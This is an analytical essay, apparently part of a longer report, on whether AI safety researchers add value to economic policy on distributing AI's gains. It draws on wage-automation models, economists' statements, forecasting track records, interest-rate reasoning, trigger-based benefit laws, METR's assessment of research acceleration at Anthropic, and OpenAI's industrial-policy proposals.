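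For a given stock of capital, automation first raises wages, because the economy gets more productive and still needs people for the remaining tasks. Later it lowers them, because there are too many workers for the tasks that are left. How soon labour stops being scarce depends on the amount of capital. If every worker has ten machines, each as productive as a person, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point, some people have to do work that a machine could do, and a worker earns only what a machine earns. The fall in wages can be sudden. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of only 0.2, total wages peak when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and are about 85 per cent lower by the time machines can do 91 per cent.

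An elasticity of 0.5 gave labour 99.9 per cent of income in the simpler formula. In Korinek and Suh's model, the same elasticity makes tasks complementary, which protects workers only as long as some of those tasks need a person. Once machines can do all of them, labour's share with a thousand machines per worker would be 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

The simulations cover four cases. Korinek and Suh took the dates for full automation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

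| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

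In the model's two AGI cases, the wage settles at a little over a third of its starting level. The economy then grows by 18 per cent a year, doubling about every four years, while the wage stays flat. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek warns that the average worker could lose a great deal of income under AGI.

Several changes to the model alter the result. If AI also speeds up research, better technology raises all returns, including wages. If society reserves enough jobs for humans, perhaps including priests and judges, wages can keep growing even when machines could do all the work. Scarce resources have the opposite effect. If a tenth of income goes to minerals or land, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even under business as usual. Someone who expects AGI still has to judge which of these conditions will hold, and most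 of them concern law, custom and natural resources rather than AI.

The main model also leaves out differences between households, because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household loses its pay but collects the returns on a fast-growing stock of machines, so it ends up richer. Many real households own little besides their ability to work. The model shows how large the problem could be for them, but it can't be used to compare the taxes or ownership rules that might solve it.

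Economists built this model with some help from the safety community. Korinek and Suh justify their limit on the complexity of human tasks partly with an estimate of the brain's computing power that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for a large funder of safety work. They also thank Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could speed up economic growth, and seminar participants at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These contributions took much less time than changing careers would have.

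### Economists who start from the scenario

The number of economists willing to work this way has grown quickly. Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* in 2025. They open by complaining that institutions and economic models are struggling to keep pace with AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). An earlier version, the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), drew on a March 2024 workshop at Asilomar in California and already named a broad distribution of the benefits as an aim. The 2025 agenda's nine "grand challenges" include income distribution, decision-making power and AI safety.

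In September 2025 the three held a conference at Stanford for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation whose working papers most economists read. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reproduce Brynjolfsson's instructions to the participants in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. He asked them to suspend disbelief and assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and means millions of AI systems that match or beat the brightest people in almost every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times as fast. The economists then had to work out what would follow in their own specialities.

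This weakens the claim that safety researchers have a special advantage. If economists lack only the right starting assumption, someone can explain it to them in a paragraph, and in this case another economist supplied it.

The resulting volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, contains sixteen studies, and several of them address points that Byrnes accused economists of missing. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise them, Coyle and Poquiz explain how GDP would fail to capture the effects of AI. Chad Jones's baseline estimate is that a society should spend about 16 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk of extinction. Restrepo treats AI as a direct replacement for workers. He finds that labour's share of income approaches zero and that wages move towards the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If $2 of computing could replace an hour of a bookkeeper's time, for instance,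 bookkeepers couldn't earn much more than $2 an hour for long.

Two other studies address who gets the gains. Athey and Morton find that workers in countries that import AI could lose their jobs and then pay high prices to a foreign monopoly. Such a country can end up worse off even though AI makes it more productive. Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could raise money once wages no longer provide much of it. They suggest moving first from taxes on labour to taxes on consumption, and later taxing autonomous AI systems. Few safety researchers could have derived their formula, in which the best tax rate on AI depends on how patient people are (how much they value future income against present income) and not on how productive the AI is.

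Some chapters follow the volume's starting assumption further than others. Manning and Aguirre, for example, identify 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. That helps in planning for the next few years, but is much less useful for understanding an economy in which AI can also do the jobs those workers would move to. NBER rules also forbid policy recommendations, so the volume analyses possible taxes without recommending which one a legislature should pass. A safety organisation is free to recommend one, but so is a think tank staffed by economists.

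One critic put the number of economists who take transformative AI seriously at under a dozen. Growiec thinks this is clearly too low but agrees that the subject remains a niche. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now offers a course on it, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, whose syllabus covers inequality, existential risk and AI governance. The readings include papers by Acemoglu and other economists, as well as work by Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, two philosophers who influenced the safety community.

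### The Nobel laureates' statement

On 13 July 2026 a much larger group of economists endorsed preparing for the scenario. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, though Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* counted fifteen. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised the statement. Two of the four worked at organisations where AI safety is a central concern, including Korinek, who was on leave from his university and had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March.

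Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints the full four-sentence statement. The signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job losses as a possible risk and much higher living standards as a possible benefit. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make AI complement people and benefit society. They don't mention a tax, a transfer or a public fund, or say who should own the AI companies.

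Within days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000. The laureates include Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the American central bank, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, signed too. He said that leaving the matter to market forces risked leaving most citizens behind (Associated Press, *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact*, 2026). In the Stanford announcement, Agrawal said that AI could either raise living standards widely or severely concentrate wealth, depending on how people redesign their institutions now.

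Signing the statement doesn't show that these economists now expect what safety researchers expect. Every prediction in it contains "may" or "could", so someone who gives transformative AI a 5 per cent chance could honestly sign it. Acemoglu and Cowen both signed, although Byrnes had used them as examples of economists who don't understand AGI, and Cunningham had listed Cowen among those who doubt that AGI would radically change the economy. A month earlier, half of the 16 leading economists in a Wall Street Journal survey had said that AI would bring no net change in jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

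The signatories also want different things. In a post that Axios quoted, Acemoglu said the present pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so he wants to steer companies towards AI that complements workers. Someone else could sign because they think AGI is coming anyway and want a tax system ready for it. The first approach tries to keep wages high, and the second prepares for low wages by paying people in some other way. The choice involves a trade-off in Korinek and Suh's model, where slowing automation gives workers large gains but the economy loses a growing fraction of its output. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution rejects both approaches. He objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. His objection would stand even if he accepted the scenario, because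 it concerns what governments can usefully do in advance.

Many economists already take AI seriously, so a safety researcher who only advises them to do so tells many of them nothing new. Economists may still need help applying the assumption of transformative AI consistently. For example, a safety researcher reading a draft on retraining could ask which jobs the retrained workers would do, and whether AI could do those too. Checking a draft this way takes an afternoon, and economists who attended the Stanford conference could also do it.

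The models also need better inputs. Restrepo's result depends on the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and someone who runs AI systems every day may know more about that than a labour economist. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse after 3 years or nearly 20, depending on which end of a range that Hinton gave in 2023 is used. A government would need very different policies in the two cases, since it could build up a public investment fund in 20 years but would barely have time to pass the law creating one in 3. Safety researchers could help if they can estimate the dates better than Hinton did.

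## Experience with forecasting

People around AI safety have spent years trying to predict when AGI will arrive more accurately than Hinton has, and a few of them are well known for it. For this experience to help with distribution, they must have forecast AI progress better than other people have, and their skill must extend to forecasting its effects on jobs and incomes. Distribution policy must also depend on such forecasts, because better forecasts wouldn't improve a policy that makes sense under all of them.

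### Records on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, meaning people with a measured record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The experts overlap with the AI safety community but are not the same group. About two in five had attended an effective altruism meetup, against one in eleven superforecasters. Answers are now known for 38 of the 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that then occurred:

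| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts rated these results two and a half times as likely, but they still gave each one less than a 50% chance. All four results also depend on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones.

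Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts did worse on the 2024 price of green hydrogen, with a median forecast of $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and a real price of $7.50. Perhaps experts simply expect more from the technologies they study, which helped them with AI and hurt them with hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

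A smaller experiment, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, gives clearer evidence that people who work on AI are better at forecasting its progress. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress at first on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. But machine-learning researchers aren't necessarily safety researchers, and people who build models may learn to expect faster progress even if they don't worry about catastrophe.

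The community's most famous forecast is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected chatbots to come first, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that check one another's work. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 entirely correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong. The entirely correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The overall result is impressive for a story about a technology that hardly anyone was using, though it depends on one person's judgment of what counted as correct.

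Kokotajlo's forecast is weaker evidence about safety researchers in general, because people remember the forecasters who were right. Suppose 200 people had published scenarios in 2021, each with a 1 in 50 chance of matching events that well by luck. About four would have succeeded, and nobody would be discussing the other 196. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo himself told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had reasoned about the obvious next steps but had been lucky with the exact years. He also said that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI too early, though he thinks that far more people erred by dismissing it.

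One remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *2025 in AI predictions* collects them from many people, including a journalist who expected a company to claim AGI by 2026 or 2027 and a writer who thought AI wouldn't be doing every human job within two years. Another remedy is to follow a forecaster who is already famous. Kokotajlo and several colleagues published his second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is a fairer test than his first because people were watching from the start. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than any human.

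His organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. The 65 per cent figure depends on how the grades are combined. A plain average of all 15 numerical predictions, seven of which concern computing power, gives 75 per cent. In April 2026 an outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. Most of the rest were just starting to come true or couldn't be tested yet.

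The comparison with *AI 2027* changed sharply in November 2026. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the co-author with the most aggressive forecast in the group, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. The group now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and gives AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

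Others read the same evidence differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the extra computing power that Anthropic used for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. He also argues that faster AI research doesn't show how soon AI will master other work, where useful training data may be harder to collect. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks many people should have made it months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own pace. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. Measured by the speed of research, however, the same scenario was five months too slow as of November 2026.

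These forecasters have also revised their forecasts a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Four months afterwards, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The November update brought the dates for automated research forward again. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a finance ministry that followed these forecasts would have slowed its plans once and sped them up twice within a year.

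Safety researchers have also underestimated AI progress at times. A researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research expected AI to handle tasks about 4 times as long as usual when the results are easy and inexpensive to check. His *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the real figure at around 20. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's ten predictions for the year. By August, one was already wrong because AI had learned to play Pokémon better than expected.

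People close to AI have probably been less surprised by its progress than general-purpose forecasters, and a few safety researchers have forecast it unusually well. This record makes them worth consulting, but it doesn't justify treating any one of their predicted dates as settled, particularly when those dates shift by years between updates.

### From AI capabilities to wages

None of these evaluations covers forecasts of wages, employment or inequality. The closest question in the 2022 tournament is about labour force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it can't be scored until 2030. Until then, there is no good record of scored forecasts to show that people who predict AI well can also predict its effects on workers.

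Some AI safety researchers have also forecast other economic quantities. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI had not increased GDP growth by 2026, and chatbots had hundreds of millions of regular users. He told Collier that chatbots already had billions of users, and that he had, if anything, slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. One of its authors has since written at Second Thoughts that revenue has moved further ahead of the prediction.

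Other revenue forecasts were less accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey meant to track something like the *AI 2027* view of the world. AI Futures Project reports that respondents overestimated the best score on the bug-fixing test at the end of 2025, predicting 88 per cent when it reached 81, but predicted only about half the AI companies' combined revenue. This suggests that predicting what AI can do and predicting what people will pay for it are partly separate skills.

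Revenue is also a poor measure of who gains or loses. An accounting firm that pays $1 million a year for AI may have dismissed twenty bookkeepers, or kept them all and taken on more clients. The AI developer records the same revenue in both cases. To find out which happened, someone has to study the firm, its customers and the bookkeepers' next jobs.

The best forecasters have made mistakes about what companies, governments and the public would do with AI, and the distribution of its gains depends on this. Kokotajlo was largely right about what models would be able to do, but he expected far more AI propaganda than appeared. He also expected the internet to split into separate systems for different political camps, and new chip factories to open sooner than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in an influential 2024 essay. *Situational Awareness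 a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, as a clear miss. Whether these models fade directly affects who gets the gains, because a developer can't charge an insurer nearly all of what it saves on its claims department if a free model does the job almost as well.

Kokotajlo rejects one version of this criticism, calling it a myth that people who expect rapid AI progress generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He says he had forecast little physical change apart from the chip factories, and no self-driving cars. Good forecasting habits may also carry over from one subject to another. Lifland, for instance, ranked first in a forecasting contest run by the think tank RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten. Someone like him would probably forecast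 wages better than an average safety researcher, and perhaps better than many economists. But that would be because he is a good forecaster, and a government could hire good forecasters who have never worked on AI safety.

Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict workers' share of income, which also depends on how easily capital replaces labour. Policymakers therefore need conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome assuming a stated scenario occurs. Safety forecasters can help to state the scenario, such as AI doing any office job for less than the minimum wage by 2030. Predicting what clerks would then earn is mostly work for economists, who haven't shown that they can do it accurately either.

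### Reading expectations from interest rates

Economists can use real interest rates (rates after inflation) to gauge what people expect from AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from the idea that people who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now and would rather borrow to spend some of that wealth today. Lenders can then charge more, so real rates should rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which should raise rates too, so the method works without deciding whether alignment will succeed.

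In the standard textbook version, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30 per cent in 20 years' time, the rate would be 31 per cent from then on, and a 30-year loan made today would have to pay about 12 per cent a year on average.

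Actual long-term rates were far below that when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They said that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argued for the first explanation and called a one-year real rate of 1.2 per cent "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. But a one-year rate mostly reflects the coming year, so it is weak evidence about 2043. The 30-year rate, then 1.6 per cent, is more relevant.

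But even the 30-year rate is an imprecise measure of expectations when people are unsure. Suppose lenders in the example give the growth jump a 10 per cent chance and otherwise expect growth to stay at 2 per cent. The 30-year rate rises only from 3 to about 3.3 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, it rises to about 5.1 per cent. A dollar repaid in 30 years is worth far more to people if they are still relatively poor, so the future without the jump largely determines what they will pay for the loan today. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at 2 per cent or 10 per cent.

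The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI makes today's goods more plentiful, people may well want to borrow against their future wealth. If it produces an expensive new treatment that adds 40 healthy years to a person's life, many would start saving to afford it, which would push rates down. Someone who expects a catastrophe may also keep saving in case it never comes. Rates also move for many other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing, so a rise wouldn't prove that investors had started to believe in AGI.

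The effect of expected AI on interest rates also depends on who will own the AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more of its labour. Households therefore want to keep their wealth until then, and they demand much higher interest to lend it. Interest rates in the model reach 10 to 16 per cent before the technology exists, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition for wealth. So an analyst who uses interest rates to estimate when AI will arrive must first make an assumption about distribution, the problem the estimate was meant to help with.

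Interest rates are still a useful check on the community's forecasts, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Anyone can look up the rates without consulting a safety researcher. But a policymaker can learn very little from them about whether clerks will still have jobs in 2030.

### When a better forecast changes the decision

A government can sometimes decide how to prepare without an accurate forecast. Suppose it can prepare for rapid AI progress by building a system that could pay every adult within a week, including those without a bank account. The system costs 1 unit to build and, if rapid progress occurs, saves the government 10 units it would otherwise lose to delay, fraud and hardship. The expected saving is 10 units multiplied by the chance of rapid progress, so anyone who thinks that chance is above 10 per cent should support building the system.

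Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and a safety forecaster gives it 50 per cent. The economist expects preparation to save 1.4 units and the forecaster expects it to save 5. Both savings are more than the cost, so both people should recommend building the system. They could argue about the evidence for a year without changing the decision.

If preparation would save only 4 units, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 25 per cent. The economist now expects a saving of 0.56 units and should reject the plan, while the forecaster expects 2 and should accept it. The better forecast is worth having here because the two lead to different decisions. Following the economist would give up an expected net gain of 1 unit if the chance is really 50 per cent, and following the forecaster would bring an expected net loss of 0.44 units if it is really 14 per cent.

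The threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the average saving from it, and safety forecasters supply neither number. Suppose the payment system costs 1 unit to prepare and saves 20 units if rapid progress makes wages collapse, but nothing if wages hold up. If economists think wages would collapse in half of all cases of rapid progress, the average saving is 10 units and the threshold is 10 per cent. If they think wages would collapse in one case out of five, the average saving is 4 units and the threshold is 25 per cent. Both 14 and 50 per cent exceed the first threshold, but they fall on either side of the second, so whether the gap between them matters depends on how likely wages are to collapse given rapid progress. Safety forecasters have no scored record on conditional forecasts of this kind.

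Policies differ in how likely rapid AI progress must be before they are worth pursuing, so a forecast can decide the case for one policy and be useless for another. Drafting an emergency benefits law takes a few civil servants several months, and it would be worth doing even if rapid progress were quite unlikely. Replacing most taxes on wages with taxes on consumption would be expensive and unpopular, and could do harm if wages held up. Safety researchers with a good forecast should take it to the people considering the tax reform, who need it much more than the people drafting the emergency law.

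### Policies with a trigger

Legislators can avoid some of the forecasting by writing a condition into the law. For example, a benefits law could start monthly payments when the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work falls four percentage points below its average for the previous three years. A legislator who thinks rapid progress has a 14 per cent chance and one who thinks it has a 50 per cent chance can both vote for this, because it costs little if employment never falls that far. They don't need to agree on when AGI will arrive, though they still need to agree on the size of the payments and how to fund them.

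The law needs a measure that can distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by a recession. A severe recession could also push employment down by four points, and the government might not want a banking crisis to trigger a permanent scheme. Requiring labour's share of income to fall as well as employment would rule out many false alarms. In an ordinary recession profits usually fall faster than wages, so labour's share tends to rise, whereas it should fall if AI is replacing workers and its owners are keeping the proceeds. The second condition would also delay the payments, since statisticians publish figures for labour's share later than employment figures and often revise them.

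A trigger based on what AI can do would give earlier warning, and safety researchers know more about building such measures than most economists do. But these measures are easy to dispute. After adjusting OpenAI's figures, Naam finds that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 per cent reliability in the company's real work, and tasks of about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. If a law took effect once AI could reliably do a task that takes a person eight hours, it would already apply under the benchmark measure, but under Naam's measure the task length would have to double about five more times. Companies facing a new tax would hire experts to defend the shorter figure.

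Triggers also work only for policies that a government can start quickly. It can begin monthly payments within weeks if the payment system is ready, but a public investment fund may need decades to grow. If a government waits for employment to fall before buying shares in AI companies, it will probably pay a price that already reflects the profits it hoped to share.

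## Access to the companies that build frontier AI

An AI developer can see a customer hand its bookkeeping to a model months before any bookkeeper shows up in the unemployment figures. It also knows what its next models can do, and its directors decide whether to offer the public a share of the profits. Some safety researchers work at these companies, used to work there or have friends there, so they may be able to help with sharing the gains in ways that a professor of public finance can't.

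"Access" can mean information, influence over company decisions or a reputation for understanding AI, and a person may have one without the others. The information includes usage records, the abilities of unreleased models and figures on how much faster the company's own staff work with AI. It could show which tasks businesses are handing over to AI and the cost of replacing an hour of someone's work, which limits wages in Restrepo's model. Influence can affect whether a developer gives away shares, what it charges customers in poor countries and which taxes its lobbyists oppose. A junior engineer may use an unreleased model every day but have no say over profits. A reputation for expertise gets a proposal in front of legislators and journalists, whether or not the proposal is good. A well-known former employee may get meetings with senators without knowing anything about last month's usage.

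### What usage data can show

Anthropic regularly publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use its model Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* from September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues) found that people in richer countries use Claude much more. Each 1 per cent of extra income per person was associated with about 0.7 per cent more use. The report also found that businesses connecting their own software to Claude mostly delegate whole tasks to it. About 77 per cent of that use looked like automation, compared with roughly half of the conversations in the chat app.

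Economists without the company's records would have struggled to produce either figure, and both are relevant to who gains. The first suggests that the benefits are going mainly to places that are already rich. The second is harder to interpret, because usage records are no better than revenue at showing whether workers lost their jobs. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked information about what happens outside people's sessions with Claude. In April it had started a survey asking users how AI was changing their work and opportunities, but a survey of users misses workers who lost their jobs to Claude and never used it.

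OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), came from a team that included its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham, and the Harvard economist David Deming. The team found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent of all messages in about a year. Use for work was more common among educated people in well-paid professions. A later OpenAI analysis counted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, the analysis showed that senior and heavy users mostly work through OpenAI's coding agent, while individual customers still mostly chat. If delegating whole tasks produces most of the financial gains, people who are already doing well may be getting most of them, but token counts aren't enough to confirm this.

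The companies' data hasn't yet settled the largest question, which is whether AI is costing people their jobs. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research and saw no significant effect on the American labour market yet, according to Fortune (2026). One of his figures was the public unemployment rate, 4.2 per cent in June. A month earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. McCrory's finding doesn't contradict that warning, which was about the future. It is mildly reassuring that an employee could publish something less alarming than the chief executive's warnings. But a reassuring finding also suits a company that wants customers and investors, so a better test of McCrory's independence would be a finding that hurt sales.

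### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Information about the companies' own research is less directly relevant to distribution, but it can help governments judge how long they have to prepare. Anthropic has reported that its developers now produce eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. According to The Decoder, the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and the median estimate in a survey of 130 employees was a fourfold gain.

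In July 2026, METR (2026) used economists' production functions to estimate how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. Suppose researchers spent a fraction *β* of their time on code before AI, and AI multiplies their code output by *M*. In the simplest version, total output rises by a factor of *M*ᵝ. If *β* is a half and *M* is 8, that factor is about 2.8. Changing the assumption about how easily code can substitute for other work has little effect, giving a range of 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. All these figures assume that AI helps only with code, so the true gain could be higher.

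The weak point in this calculation is *M*. If half the code they now produce is padding, so that *M* is really 4, the gain falls to 2. METR pointed out that Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle the value of *M*. An economist could have done the algebra in a few minutes, but could not have checked *M* without that data either.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers then examined Anthropic's internal data on training and computing power, saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. This work produced the finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*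 reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls and were rating their own speed rather than the company's.

METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had already published with one of its models, because METR included unreleased models. A finance ministry that had planned around 1.7 would have had little reason to change its plans. But Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone relying only on released models could have doubted that there was any acceleration, because those models also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The data on unreleased models made that explanation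 much harder to defend.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR accepts that readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a statement that the company removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible. But according to Zvi, the deletions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Bottlenecks could determine whether a government has three years or nearly twenty to prepare for a collapse in wages.

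METR has still been willing to criticise the company that gave it access. It found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Company reviews don't always end in heavy deletions, either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and apart from exceptions marked in the text, METR withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

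METR's work is probably the best evidence that the safety community has useful access to AI companies. METR had tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others for years before this assessment, and a newly formed group of labour economists would have found it hard to get the same invitation. Its findings also persuaded people whom the companies' own statements had not persuaded, presumably because METR had seen the data and held no shares in the companies.

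A similar team could study how the gains from AI are distributed. It might compare staffing and pay at 500 businesses before and after they automated a task with Claude. The businesses would have to agree, and the team would need a labour economist to separate the effect of AI from other events, such as a lost contract or a rise in interest rates. METR's role would be to get the team access to Anthropic.

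### What OpenAI has proposed

Influence over the companies is harder to observe than access to information, but their published plans for sharing the gains give some clues. OpenAI published its plan, a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, in April 2026. About half of its 20 ideas are economic, including moving taxes from wages towards capital and AI profits, a public wealth fund in which every citizen has a stake, shorter hours or better pay when AI raises productivity, and benefits that expand automatically when job losses pass a set threshold.

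OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* says that the company's policy and research teams developed the ideas together, but it doesn't list the people involved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, discussed the ideas at a public event with Joshua Achiam and Adrien Ecoffet, two colleagues who have worked on safety. Achiam used to lead a team called Mission Alignment, and Ecoffet co-wrote a paper on how weaker supervisors might control stronger models. Their appearance at the event suggests that people with a safety background had a part in the paper, though it doesn't prove that either of them wrote it.

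The paper doesn't oblige OpenAI to share anything. OpenAI describes the ideas as "early and exploratory" on the accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It offered a workshop in Washington, fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was still considering whom to fund.

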